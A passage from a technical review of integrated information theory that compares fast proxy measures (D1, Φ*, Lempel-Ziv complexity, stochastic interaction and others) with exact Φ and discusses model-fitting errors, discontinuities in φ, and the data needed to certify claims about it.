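The substitutes that are easier to compute keep some of the ideas behind Φ and leave out most of the calculation. Two earlier examples help show what each substitute measures. By the simple formula, the pair of units that copy each other has 2 bits of integrated information, and the pair in which each unit copies itself has none.

D1 is the number of states that a network can enter from some state. Both pairs can enter all four of their states, so D1 is 4 for each and does not distinguish them. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard a recording is to compress by counting the new patterns that appear as a program reads it. A unit that alternates between on and off produces few new patterns. An irregular sequence and pure noise both produce many, and the recording alone isn't enough to tell which of them produced a high score.

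Φ*, the substitute that Tsuchiya helped to develop, measures how much information about a system's past an observer loses by treating the parts as independent when reconstructing the past from the present. Stochastic interaction is the extra uncertainty about the next state that comes from predicting each part from its own present state alone. Both measures give the correct 2 bits and 0 bits for the two pairs.

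The last measure, the mutual information between the parts at a single moment, is zero for both pairs. If all four states are equally common, knowing whether one unit is on now gives no information about whether the other is on now, even when each is about to copy the other.

The table shows how closely each substitute tracked a network's peak Φ, the highest Φ it has in any state. The figures for the three shortcuts are linear correlations and the others are rank correlations. The times are averages for densely connected networks of six units.

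| Method | Correlation with peak Φ | Time for six units |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1 | 2.6 hours |
| Whole system | 0.98 | 2.3 hours |
| No new concepts | above 0.99 | 2 hours |
| Cut-one | above 0.99 | 15 minutes |
| Φ from the 2008 version of the theory | 0.84 | 12 minutes |
| D1 | 0.83 | 0.0001 seconds |
| Φ* | 0.82 | 0.6 seconds |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.72 | 0.02 seconds |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.54 | 0.4 seconds |
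| Mutual information | 0.31 | 0.06 seconds |

No measure in the table is both fast and above 0.9. The time for D1 is misleading because the calculation starts from the full transition probability matrix, which is unmanageably large for big networks. Φ* needs only a recording, but the software in this test searched every way of dividing the network into two parts, and big networks have too many to search. Of the three best fast measures, only Lempel-Ziv complexity avoids both problems, and it is the least accurate of the three.

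Researchers still use the weaker measures. *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* applies Φ*, stochastic interaction and mutual information to rat brain activity. It compares them with another substitute, an index of how complex the brain's response to stimulation is.

### One number for many states

A six-unit network has 64 states, each with its own Φ, but only one D1, so Nilsen and colleagues compared the substitute measures with peak Φ, which they interpret as a network's capacity for consciousness rather than its present level. They also tried to estimate the Φ of a particular state from the part of the recording that began in that state, but they told the reviewers that this did not work in general. Tsuchiya had objected that Φ*, stochastic interaction and mutual information by definition do not depend on the state, so it was unclear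 what the attempt could show.

He also questioned using the peak. A network with a very high Φ in one state and almost none in the others would count as highly conscious by its peak but hardly conscious by its average. In practice, the two had a linear correlation of about 0.92, and using the average instead made little difference to the results. But the average was much lower than the peak. On the line Nilsen and colleagues fitted to their data, a peak of 2 corresponds to an average of about 0.6. Even a perfect estimate of the peak would therefore be a poor guide to the network's Φ at a given moment.

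*Integrated Information and State Differentiation* (Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi, 2016) offers some hope that the problem disappears in large systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, almost every state of a system with a very high average Φ has a Φ close to that average. But one of the conditions is that Φ varies little between states compared with its average, which almost assumes the conclusion.

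### How easy cases raise the correlation

Most of the 2,032 networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1. A peak of 0 means that some cut makes no difference, as in a network whose signals only flow forwards. A peak of 1 usually means that the core of the network is a simple loop, with each unit passing its state to the next. When Nilsen and colleagues removed both kinds, the rank correlations of the easier-to-compute measures fell, from 0.83 to 0.70 for D1, from 0.82 to 0.70 for Φ*, and from 0.72 to 0.62 for Lempel-Ziv complexity. The 2008 version of Φ, previously the best of the measures outside the exact calculation, dropped below all three, while the correlations of the shortcuts barely changed.

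Easy cases can inflate a proxy's correlation with integrated information (Φ), as an invented example shows. Suppose sixty out of a hundred networks have a Φ of zero. A proxy gives all sixty the same low score and gives the other forty higher scores in random order. Its rank correlation with Φ is 0.92 across all hundred networks but about zero across the forty with nonzero Φ, so it is useless for comparing two integrated networks.

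The real measures did much better than this, since 0.70 is still a substantial correlation. Part of the drop would be expected with any imperfect proxy, because correlations usually shrink when the remaining systems are more alike. The correlation for the full set is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to separate integrated networks from the rest, and Nilsen and colleagues think a fast way of doing this would be valuable in itself. A researcher who already knows that the systems are integrated, and wants to know which is more so, can expect a correlation of about 0.70 at best.

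A rank correlation of 0.70 is low for judging individual networks. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, the proxy would put about one pair of networks in four in the wrong order. Averages over large groups would be more reliable, because many of the individual errors would cancel out. Nilsen and colleagues similarly conclude that the best easily computed measures could be useful for comparing groups but are unreliable for single networks.

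Network size may have raised the correlations as well. The average Φ of a state rose from 0.015 in three-unit networks to 0.386 in six-unit ones, and the highest possible D1 rose from 8 to 64. The number of units alone would therefore predict Φ to some extent. The reported correlations pool all four sizes, so they don't show how much better Φ can be predicted by adding a substitute to the number of units.

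### Low scores are more informative than high ones

For most of the easily computed measures, networks with low scores had a low peak Φ, but networks with high scores had peaks ranging from low to high. Nilsen and colleagues suggest using the measures as negative markers, to identify networks that are not highly integrated. The measures would be least reliable among the high-scoring networks, which is where a search for the most integrated networks would focus.

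For D1, a theorem by Marshall and colleagues helps to explain this pattern. Their formula sets an upper limit on a network's average Φ:

average Φ ≤ (2^n − 1) · (n/2) · (n·D1/2^(n+1) + 2·D2)

Here n is the number of units, and D2 measures how far apart the network's possible states are. D2 is highest when every unit is equally likely to be on or off at the next step. Reaching few states lowers the maximum possible Φ, but a network that reaches many states can still have a low Φ. For example, the pair of units that copy themselves reaches every state but has zero Φ, and a random signal also reaches every state without being integrated.

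The limit is too loose to serve as an estimate of Φ. It is 120 for four units with the highest possible D1 and D2, but a typical four-unit network in the 2016 study had an average Φ of about 1.4, even though simulated evolution had selected the networks for integration.

Φ* seemed to rise linearly with peak Φ in one group of networks, but another group had a high Φ* and a low peak Φ. The likely reason is the direction of the cuts. Suppose unit A influences unit B, but B does not influence A. Version 3.0 can cut the connections from B to A and leave those from A to B intact. Since there are no connections from B to A, the cut loses nothing and Φ is zero. Φ* separates the two units completely, so it also counts the information that flows from A to B. Nilsen and colleagues say this could make Φ* and similar measures too high for networks with one-way signals and for simple loops.

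The measures that are quick to compute all treat the network as a single whole, while Φ in version 3.0 of integrated information theory depends on every group of units within it. A measure that combined results from many groups might do better, but each added unit doubles the number of groups.

### Lower correlations in an earlier test

The 2016 study had already compared some easily computed measures with the average Φ of version 3.0, and found weaker relationships. Marshall and colleagues evolved 56 small simulated networks, each with three or four internal units and a few sensors and motors. The linear correlation with average Φ was 0.67 for D1 and 0.45 for D2. They also recorded the networks' responses to a varied series of inputs, and the Lempel-Ziv complexity of these responses had a correlation of only 0.41 with average Φ.

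Nilsen and colleagues considered three explanations for the difference. Their own results changed little when they replaced peak Φ with the average, or when they used the whole network instead of its most integrated part. They concluded that the likely cause was the type of unit. Units in the earlier study could follow any logical rule, while theirs could only add up inputs and compare the total with a threshold. A single threshold unit cannot behave like the stairwell lamp, which is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Their test therefore left out units that respond only to a combination of inputs, which may be particularly hard for simple measures to handle.

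This explanation is plausible, but easy cases could account for much of the gap. The 56 networks had all evolved to be integrated, so none had a Φ of zero. Without its own easy cases, the 2019 test gives a correlation of 0.70 for D1, close to the earlier study's 0.67. With only 56 networks, the true correlation could be between about 0.49 and 0.79 because of sampling error. The correlations for Lempel-Ziv complexity differ more, at 0.62 and 0.41, but the earlier study made its recordings by stimulating the sensors, not by setting the internal units to every possible state. That method also lowered the correlation for D1 from 0.67 to 0.52.

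The paper's other reviewer thought the analysis was sound but asked what it added to earlier comparisons of such measures. Nilsen and colleagues replied that the best-known comparison had checked whether substitutes agreed with one another, while theirs checked them against Φ. They claim only that agreement with Φ on small networks is necessary for using a substitute to test the theory, and say it is uncertain whether their results extend to larger systems.

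### Tests against version 4.0

The definition of integrated information has changed since 2019, and there is little evidence on how well the substitutes track the new version. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that nobody has systematically validated measures such as Φ* against φ_s, the system integrated information defined in version 4.0 of the theory. They add that nobody has systematically measured the error of the shortcuts.

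Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) came closest to a later test in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*. They trained simulated agents to steer around a racetrack without touching the walls, and calculated several measures on each agent's internal model of its surroundings. The models had two, three or four binary units, with 1,000 agents for each size. The Φ of version 4.0 correlated with both φ_s and the Φ of version 3.0, and more weakly with two simpler quantities. One adds up how much each unit's next state depends on the present states of the other units, and the other measures the overall statistical dependence among the model's variables.

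Langer and colleagues find even a weak correlation surprising because the formulas differ so much, and they take it as evidence that the theory is fairly consistent. The result is less encouraging for someone who needs a substitute that is easier to compute, since the simpler quantities agreed least with the new Φ. The study did not include Φ* or Lempel-Ziv complexity, and it could not test models much larger than four units because the exact measures take too much computation.

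Repeating the 2019 test with the latest definition of φ_s, the 2025 refinement that Tanabe used, would require networks with some randomness. The 2,032 networks in that test are all deterministic, so they would all have a φ_s of zero, and the correlation would be undefined. Lempel-Ziv complexity might track φ_s especially poorly in the new test, because it also rises with noise.

The substitutes can be tested against exact values of integrated information, but again only for tiny systems. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) calculates these values for networks of four and five units.

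For larger networks, Marshall and colleagues propose checking a random sample of states and cuts and reporting a range of uncertainty. But φ_s depends on the weakest cut, which a sample can easily miss. If only one of an eight-unit system's 510,313 cuts is the weakest, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance of including it. The researchers hope to improve the odds by using the network's wiring to choose which cuts to sample. They also plan to measure the error on networks small enough for exact calculation, see how it changes with size and wiring, and extrapolate to larger ones.

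## Do the substitutes agree with one another?

Researchers can't compute integrated information exactly for systems of more than about a dozen units, but they can compute several substitutes on the same system and compare the results. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six measures on networks of two and eight units and found that no two agreed in every test.

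### Six measures

All six measures compare a system X with its parts, A and B. The subscripts 0 and 1 again stand for the present and next states. The measures depend on the states the system actually visits.

Whole-minus-sum Φ is the simple formula from earlier, I(X₀;X₁) − I(A₀;A₁) − I(B₀;B₁). Barrett and Seth introduced it in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011) because the 2008 version of Φ applies only to discrete systems without memory, which are unusual in biology.

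Stochastic interaction equals whole-minus-sum Φ plus I(A₁;B₁), the information the parts share at a single moment. Adding this term ensures that stochastic interaction is never negative.

Integrated synergy, ψ, is the information about the next state that the parts give only when taken together. Researchers disagree about how to separate it from information that the parts duplicate. Mediano and colleagues chose a definition under which ψ equals I(X₀;X₁) minus the larger of I(A₀;X₁) and I(B₀;X₁).

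*Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2016) introduced Φ*, the measure described earlier of lost information about the past. Mediano and colleagues found and corrected an error in the published formula for Gaussian systems, though the original simulations were right.

Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence of the real system from any system that has no connections between the parts. The parts of the disconnected system may still be correlated, for example because they receive the same noise.

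Causal density is the average transfer entropy from one part of a system to another, conditioned on the remaining parts. As originally defined, it does not require searching for the weakest cut.

### Two units with shared noise

Each unit in the simulations has a value that can be any number. Its next value is a weighted sum of the units' present values, plus random noise from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The two units in the smallest network follow the rule

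x₁ → a·(x₁ + x₂) + ε₁
x₂ → a·(x₁ + x₂) + ε₂

where a is the strength of the coupling, and ε₁ and ε₂ are noise terms with a variance of 1 and a correlation of c. The coupling has to stay below 0.5, or the values grow without limit. Variances and correlations describe a Gaussian system completely, so nobody has to list its states, and each measure takes little time to compute for a given cut.

As c approaches 1, both units receive nearly the same noise and become copies of each other. The whole then carries no more information than either unit alone, so Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should fall to zero.

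Whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction are easy to calculate by hand. With a = 0.4 and c = 0.9, the variance of each unit settles at 2.69 and the covariance between them at 2.59. The information that the whole carries about its next state depends on two determinants, one for the units and one for the noise. For two units, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance, which gives 0.528 for the units and 0.19 for the noise. So

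I(X₀;X₁) = ½ ln(0.528 / 0.19) = 0.511 nats

Two Gaussian quantities with correlation r have a mutual information of −½ ln(1 − r²). Each unit has a correlation of 0.785 with its own next value, so the mutual information between them is 0.479 nats. The whole system has 0.511 nats of mutual information with its next state, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 0.511 − 0.479 − 0.479, or −0.447 nats. The two units have a correlation of 0.963 at the same moment, so their mutual information is 1.309 nats. Adding this to Φ gives a stochastic interaction of 0.86 nats.

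The same kind of calculation gives the values below, in nats, all for a = 0.4.

| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.9 | c approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.09 | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.21 | 0.86 | grows without limit |
| Integrated synergy ψ | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Φ* | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Geometric Φ_G | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Causal density | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0 |

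Without shared noise, the six values are fairly close together. At c = 0.9, stochastic interaction is nearly 700 times as large as Φ*. It also exceeds the 0.51 nats of information that the whole system carries about its next state, which is a problem because it is supposed to be a portion of that information. The other five measures cannot exceed that total.

Only ψ, Φ* and causal density fall to zero, as the test requires. All three also rise with the coupling a, whereas whole-minus-sum Φ sometimes rises and sometimes falls. Mediano and colleagues conclude that ψ, Φ* and causal density reflect both integration (the units influence each other) and segregation (they still behave differently). Φ_G changes with the coupling but not with the noise. However, an endnote to *Measuring Integrated Information*, crediting an anonymous reviewer, reports that Φ_G does fall with shared noise in discrete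 systems.

The formula for ψ also fails a more basic test that the simulations didn't include. Suppose two units have no connection and receive independent noise, and each keeps 80% of its own value from one step to the next. Each unit carries 0.51 nats of information about its own next value, and the pair carries 1.02. Subtracting the larger single contribution leaves a ψ of 0.51 nats, although the units never interact. This error comes from the chosen definition of duplicated information and doesn't discredit the idea of synergy, but a researcher who used this formula on recordings could mistake each unit's memory of its own past for integration between units.

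### Six networks of eight units

Mediano and colleagues then compared six networks of eight units, with no shared noise. One was a one-way ring, in which each unit influenced only the next. Another was a two-way ring, and a third, the "small-world" network, was a two-way ring with two long-range connections added. In the fully connected network, every unit influenced every other. The last two came from Barrett and Seth's paper and were designed to have high whole-minus-sum Φ. All connections were equally strong in one of them but varied in strength in the other.

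The table gives each network's rank, with 1 for the highest value. The last column ranks the networks by their small-world index, which is high when a network has many tight clusters and short paths between any two units.

| Network | Φ_G and ψ | Whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ* | Stochastic interaction and causal density | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| High-Φ design, varying strengths | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
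| Two-way ring | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Small-world | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| High-Φ design, equal strengths | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The six measures seem to agree well. They produce only three different rankings, and the lowest rank correlation between any two measures is 0.77. Mediano and colleagues call the consistency "initially encouraging", and add that shared noise hardly changed the rankings, except those produced by whole-minus-sum Φ.

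Stochastic interaction and causal density rank the six networks identically, but on two units they move in opposite directions as the noise becomes more correlated, which the table alone gives no reason to expect.

The agreement may also have little to do with integration. As a control, Mediano and colleagues ranked the networks by I(X₀;X₁), the total information that the present state gives about the next, and got the same order as for Φ_G and ψ. This total would be high even for isolated units if each unit's present state gave a lot of information about its own next state.

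The total varies so much here because the researchers made the networks comparable by scaling the connections so that the most persistent pattern of activity in each network keeps 90% of its size from one step to the next. Every pattern in the one-way ring is this persistent, but in the fully connected network only the pattern in which all units rise and fall together is. The other patterns shrink to about 13% of their size in a single step. The total is therefore 6.6 nats for the ring and 0.9 nats for the fully connected network. The formula for ψ gives the ring 3.3 nats, the same score as eight unconnected units that each keep 90% of their own value.

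Which design scores highest also depends on the scaling. According to the endnotes, when the most persistent pattern keeps only 50% of its size, the two high-Φ designs have a higher whole-minus-sum Φ than the ring.

Mediano and colleagues expected the networks with the highest small-world index to differ from those that scored highest on the other measures. They report that the index has a rank correlation of about −0.4 with I(X₀;X₁), Φ_G, Φ* and ψ, and conclude that more structurally complex networks integrate less information. The ranks in their own table give weaker correlations of −0.2 for Φ_G and ψ and 0.03 for Φ*. Even −0.4 would be weak evidence, because two random orderings of six networks often have a correlation that large. It is safer to conclude that these measures are poor guides to small-world structure.

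### The effect of noise changes direction

Mediano and colleagues also varied the noise in larger networks. They started with the high-Φ design, in which connection strengths vary, and then generated 50 random networks for each combination of connection density and noise correlation. The table shows how each measure changed as the noise became more correlated.

| Measure | Two units | Eight units, high-Φ design | Random networks, on average |
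|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Falls below zero | Changes less and stays positive | Falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit | Rises without limit | Rises |
| Integrated synergy ψ | Falls to zero | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Φ* | Falls to zero | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Geometric Φ_G | Stays the same | Rises slightly | Rises moderately |
| Causal density | Falls to zero | Falls slightly | Falls |

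From ψ's behaviour on two units, one would expect it to fall at eight, but it rose. Φ* passed the two-unit test but moved the other way on random networks. These are all toy systems, so a substitute's behaviour can change at sizes far smaller than a brain or a large neural network.

Correlated noise had less effect on the eight-unit network than on the two-unit network, but size may not be the cause, because the wiring changed as well. In the two-unit network, both units receive the same input from the network, so identical noise makes them behave identically. The units of an irregular network receive different inputs and stay different even when they share all their noise, which probably explains the weaker effect. Separating the two influences would require varying the size while keeping the pattern of connections fixed, for instance by comparing rings of two, four and eight units.

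Many researchers think a measure of complexity should be low when units act independently, low when they all do the same thing, and highest in between. Mediano and colleagues generated many random networks and plotted each measure against the average correlation between units. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density met this expectation, peaking at intermediate correlations. Stochastic interaction mostly rose with correlation, and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell.

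The researchers treat this peak as a necessary but not sufficient property of a good measure. They checked that it was not caused by sampling more networks in the middle of the range. All the measures except Φ_G were also highest at an intermediate density of connections, but this is less informative because the scaling holds the overall strength fixed, so adding connections makes each one weaker.

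### The choice of cut

These comparisons concern the formulas, but the original measures also differ in how they divide a system into parts. Whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction use a search for the weakest cut that adjusts for the size of the parts. The search for ψ makes no such adjustment, and Φ*, Φ_G and causal density treat every unit as a separate part. If each measure had kept its own rule, differences between their results could have come from either the formulas or the cuts. Mediano and colleagues therefore used only even cuts for all six measures, splitting the eight units into two groups of four. Of the 127 ways to divide eight units in two, 35 are even.

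This makes the comparison fairer, but the results then depend on the shared rule. In the one-way ring, the weakest even cut separates two arcs of four units and gives a whole-minus-sum Φ of 1.7 nats and a ψ of 3.3. Cutting off a single unit also breaks two connections and again gives a Φ of 1.7 nats, but ψ drops to 0.8, so the choice of rule changes which measure is larger. Mediano and colleagues report that whole-minus-sum Φ behaved even more erratically when they searched all two-part cuts.

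Searching only the even cuts does not make large systems tractable either because, as Tegmark points out, most ways of dividing a system in two are nearly even. For fifty units, about 6 × 10^13 of the 5.6 × 10^14 cuts are exactly even. Treating every unit as a separate part avoids the search, but for stochastic interaction it gives the highest value of any partition, whereas the definition requires the partition whose parts are most weakly connected.

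### Choosing a measure by its properties

Tegmark tried to settle the choice by first listing the properties that a measure ought to have. He describes each measure by four decisions: how to construct a divided version of the system, in which the parts don't interact (five options); which probabilities to compare between the real and divided systems, such as those of the future state only (four); what to assume about the present state (three); and how to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities (seven). This makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 possible measures.

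Most of the 420 measures are always zero, undefined or the same as another. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance, 21 distinct measures are left. Tegmark then requires that a measure never be negative, be zero when the parts are independent, and not automatically be zero for deterministic systems. He also prefers measures that remain finite for continuous quantities and are feasible to compute. Some measures fail badly. A few, for example, are positive only because they divide the system poorly, and would be zero with a better division.

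He ends up favouring six measures. One is the Φ of version 3.0, which he rates as the slowest to compute. Three others combine simpler formulas with its method of taking the lower of a cause value and an effect value, so that one-way signals don't count.

Another of Tegmark's favourite measures, Φ^M, is the same as stochastic interaction when a system's statistics don't change over time. It grows without limit in the two-unit test, but it satisfies all of his main requirements because none of them concerns shared noise.

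Tegmark knew about the problem and gives the example of two bits that are both off, and then either both stay off or both turn on, with equal probability. The present state gives no information about the next one, yet Φ^M is 1 bit. He calls it debatable whether this should count as integration. No information flows between the two bits, but the same information flows into both and links them. Mediano and colleagues treat it as not integration, because they require a measure to vanish as the noise becomes identical. Both positions are reasonable, so researchers have to decide what integration means before they can use a list of desirable properties to choose between the measures.

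In Tegmark's simulations, Φ^M and Φ* had similar values across 3,000 randomly generated systems. But he notes that Φ* can be far smaller than Φ^M when correlated noise dominates, as it is in the two-unit network at c = 0.9. A random sample may contain very few such systems, so the two measures can easily appear interchangeable when they are not.

### Disagreement between exact versions

Exact measures can disagree too. In the racetrack study described earlier, Langer and colleagues found that the exact versions of integrated information were correlated but differed enormously in scale, so a value of one cannot be read as a value of another.

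The versions also led to different answers to the study's question. In active inference, a theory of perception and action, an agent tries to minimise its free energy. In this experiment, free energy was how much each new observation surprised the agent, given its internal model's predictions. Some theorists had suggested that agents with lower free energy would have more integrated information.

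For agents with four units, this was clearly true of the simplest version, the sum of the units' dependence on one another, but the link was weaker for version 3.0. When Langer and colleagues compared surprise with the integrated information of the agent's state at each moment, the correlations were between 0 and −0.3 for version 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for the Φ of version 4.0, and around 0 for φ_s. They conclude that free energy seems related to the integration of information in a general sense, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as the theory defines it.

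The relationships with free energy also became stronger as the models grew from two units to four. Whether this continues in larger models is unknown.

### Do the measures have to agree?

Anil Seth, who worked on the six-measure comparison, responds to the disagreement in a NeuroBanter blog post, *Be careful what you measure*. He accepts that the disagreement is worrying if people use the measures uncritically, but he thinks comparing them helps identify which best match the intuition behind integrated information. He also thinks the measures could be useful well beyond consciousness research.

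The measures arguably need not agree, because they describe different properties. Area and population both measure a city's size, yet they can rank cities differently. Mediano and colleagues note that whole-minus-sum Φ, even when negative, makes sense as a balance between synergy and duplicated information. Causal density describes how much the parts influence each other, and Φ_G describes what the connections contribute. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity*, a later paper by Mediano, Barrett and others, likewise treats integrated information as a sign of complexity in general.

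This defence works for a researcher who names a measure and draws conclusions only about what it measures, but not for one who computes one of these measures and reports a result about "integrated information". Suppose two brain regions start to receive more shared input from an unrecorded third region. In a system like the two-unit network, stochastic interaction would rise and Φ* would fall, so two laboratories with the same recordings could report opposite findings.

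Mediano and colleagues advise caution about treating any of the six as an approximation of the Φ in versions 2 or 3 of the theory. In the test by Nilsen and colleagues, Φ* tracked the exact Φ of version 3.0 much better than stochastic interaction did. But the networks in that test were deterministic and had no shared noise, and the two measures differ most when noise is shared.

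## Can a nearly perfect model of a system still give the wrong value?

The six measures replace the formula for integrated information (φ) with a simpler one. If nobody knows the rule by which a small system changes state, a researcher can instead fit a model to observations of the system and apply the exact formula to the model. One would expect a model that predicts the system almost perfectly to have almost the right φ.

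He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested this on 200 random networks of four noisy binary units. Their φ is the system integrated information of version 4.0, with the later cap. They set each network to every possible state equally often, recorded what it did next, and fitted a model that already had the correct form, so only its parameter values had to be estimated. After 262,144 recorded transitions, the typical model was so accurate that an observer would need about 80,000 more transitions to reach odds of 20 to 1 against it. Even so, about 1% of the models gave a φ more than 20% off. With only 1,024 transitions, the share was 16% for networks whose units excite one another and 54% for networks that mix excitation and inhibition.

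Even with an error rate of 1%, a good predictive score doesn't show whether a particular model is one of those that give the wrong value. Real models also rarely start with the correct form.

### Same behaviour, different φ

A model can fail much more badly if it matches only a system's outward behaviour. He and colleagues built two four-unit systems to show this. In the recurrent network, each unit should turn on if an odd number of the other three were on, and the units follow this rule between 78% and 85% of the time. The other system is a chain. Its first unit is a coin flip, and each later unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. An experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

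In the recurrent network, the starting state of unit 1 reaches the output through all three of the other units. The starting state of each other unit reaches it by two routes, which cancel out. The output is therefore a copy of the input, except when an odd number of the four updates along the way go wrong. To find how often it matches, one converts each reliability p to 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect unit, and multiplies:

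0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155

The chain has two links, each with a strength of 0.394, and 0.394² is also 0.155. In both systems the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever state the other units start in. Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. The chain's φ is zero because nothing feeds into its first unit, so a cut there loses no information.

No number of these trials can distinguish the two systems, but recording a single interior unit can. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, this gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

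This pair behaves identically only at a delay of two steps, so an experimenter could also tell them apart by reading the output earlier or later. But He and colleagues prove that every network of this kind has a feed-forward twin, with a φ of zero, that behaves identically at any one chosen delay. The twin needs a new copy of every unit for each time step, so imitating four units over ten steps takes 44 units. Critics of integrated information theory have used this "unfolding" to argue that no experiment could support the theory. The two systems above suggest the weaker conclusion that experiments on behaviour alone could not support it.

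Recording most of the units may not be enough either. If an experimenter records three of the four units one step after setting their state, the reliability of the fourth has no effect on the data, even though it can change φ by as much as 1.13 bits. In the worst case, any valid 95% confidence interval for φ must be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, and the largest φ four units can have is 1.21 bits. More trials of the same kind do not reduce this minimum width. Waiting one more step helps, because by then the fourth unit has influenced the others.

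### Why the value can jump

The fitted models had access to every unit, so their errors did not come from missing units. Calculating φ involves choosing a cut by its loss per severed connection, so that the size of the parts does not bias the choice, and then reporting the cut's total loss. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) explains that the reported value is meant to be an absolute quantity. The two-step procedure is older than version 4.0. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) describes an early φ that was also calculated by using an adjusted score to choose a partition and then reporting the unadjusted loss.

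A nearly perfect model can give the wrong φ when two cuts have nearly equal scores. In one network that He and colleagues analyse, a cut through three connections loses 0.267 bits, and a cut through ten loses 0.889 bits. Both lose 0.089 bits per connection. If unit 3 is correct 75.7% of the time, the smaller cut has the lower score and φ is 0.27 bits. At 75.9%, the larger cut has the lower score and φ is 0.89 bits, more than three times as high.

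A cliff is a place where an arbitrarily small change in the mechanism changes the value abruptly. To see how common cliffs are, the researchers generated 400 random four-unit networks, of which 317 had a positive φ in at least one state. From each of those states they moved in two random directions, changing all the connection strengths and biases together. They found 849 cliffs, 99% of which changed φ by at least a quarter. Even the longest moves were not large, changing each of a network's 20 parameters by about 0.2 on average. Within that distance, 26% of the paths through excitatory networks and 44% of those through mixed networks crossed a cliff. Five-unit networks gave similar figures.

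A rule for breaking ties doesn't solve this problem, because it settles the value only at the tie itself, and networks on either side still have very different values. In an extreme case, all four units have a reliability of exactly 82.2% and φ is 1.13 bits. If one unit becomes less reliable by any amount, φ drops to 0.33 bits. A researcher who estimates the four reliabilities separately will almost never get four equal numbers, so the average error is still 0.80 bits even after a million transitions.

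Most of the cliffs arise because φ selects a cut by one quantity and reports another. He and colleagues checked this with a variant of φ that selects the cut with the smallest total loss and reports that same loss. The variant doesn't jump when cuts tie, because tied cuts have the same reported value. It can still jump when the calculation switches to a different cause or effect state, and such switches accounted for 129 of the 849 cliffs in φ. In the test with 262,144 transitions, every model of an excitatory network gave the variant's value to within 20%. The variant isn't part of the theory, but someone measuring integration for other reasons could prefer it.

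Cliffs also limit the accuracy of any substitute that varies smoothly with the mechanism, because its value is almost the same on both sides of a cliff. In the example with 0.27 and 0.89 bits, such a substitute must be wrong by at least 0.31 bits on one side, even if it is right nearly everywhere else. A high correlation across a random sample of networks could easily hide this error.

### The price of certifying a claim

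A researcher may need to know only whether φ is above half a bit. He et al. ask how many trials it takes to establish such a claim. They define a certificate as a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most α, however long the experiment runs.

The cost depends on how hard it is to tell the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. Their measure of this is the information distance:

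D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a · D(P_a ‖ P′_a)

Here a is a kind of trial and w_a is the share of trials of that kind. P_a gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes under the real mechanism, and P′_a gives them under a mechanism θ′ that falsifies the claim. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats. The minimum picks out the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum picks the most informative mix of trials. Any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs, on average, at least

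ln(1/α) / D*

trials. If D* is zero, as it is for the claim that the recurrent network has a positive φ when the experimenter sees only its behaviour at the two-step delay, a certificate can succeed with probability at most α, however much data it gets.

The simplest example is certifying that a coin lands heads more than half the time. Suppose it actually lands heads 60% of the time. The nearest coin for which the claim is false is a fair one, at a distance of 0.020 nats. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 3.0, so a certificate needs at least about 150 flips on average. If the coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, the margin is ten times smaller, the distance is 0.0002 nats, and the minimum is a hundred times larger, at about 15,000 flips.

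For φ, the margin is a poor guide to the cost. Take the network with the two competing cuts, and let h be its distance from the cliff on the high side, where φ is about 0.89 bits. (In units of reliability, h is the amount by which log₂ 2p for unit 3 exceeds its value at the cliff.) The claim that φ is above 0.5 holds comfortably however small h is, but the nearest falsifying mechanism is just across the cliff. Near it,

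D* = 0.594 h²

With α = 0.05, the minimum is about 500 trials at h = 0.1 and about 50,000 at h = 0.01. The table gives more exact minimums for the distances He and colleagues simulated, all less than 0.1 from the cliff, and the number of trials their own certificate took.

| h | Reliability of unit 3 (75.79% at the cliff) | φ minus 0.5 (bits) | Minimum average trials | Median trials used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
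| 0.04 | 77.9% | 0.43 | 2,980 | 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 76.3% | 0.40 | 49,800 | 500,000 |
| 0.0025 | 75.9% | 0.39 | 804,000 | 9.4 million |
| 0.000625 | 75.8% | 0.39 | 12.9 million | 176 million |

The margin barely changes from the first row to the last, while the amount of data required rises more than seven-thousandfold. The certificate used 8 to 14 times the minimum amount of data. It is guaranteed to approach that minimum only as α goes to zero, so a researcher using the usual 5% level should plan for several times the minimum.

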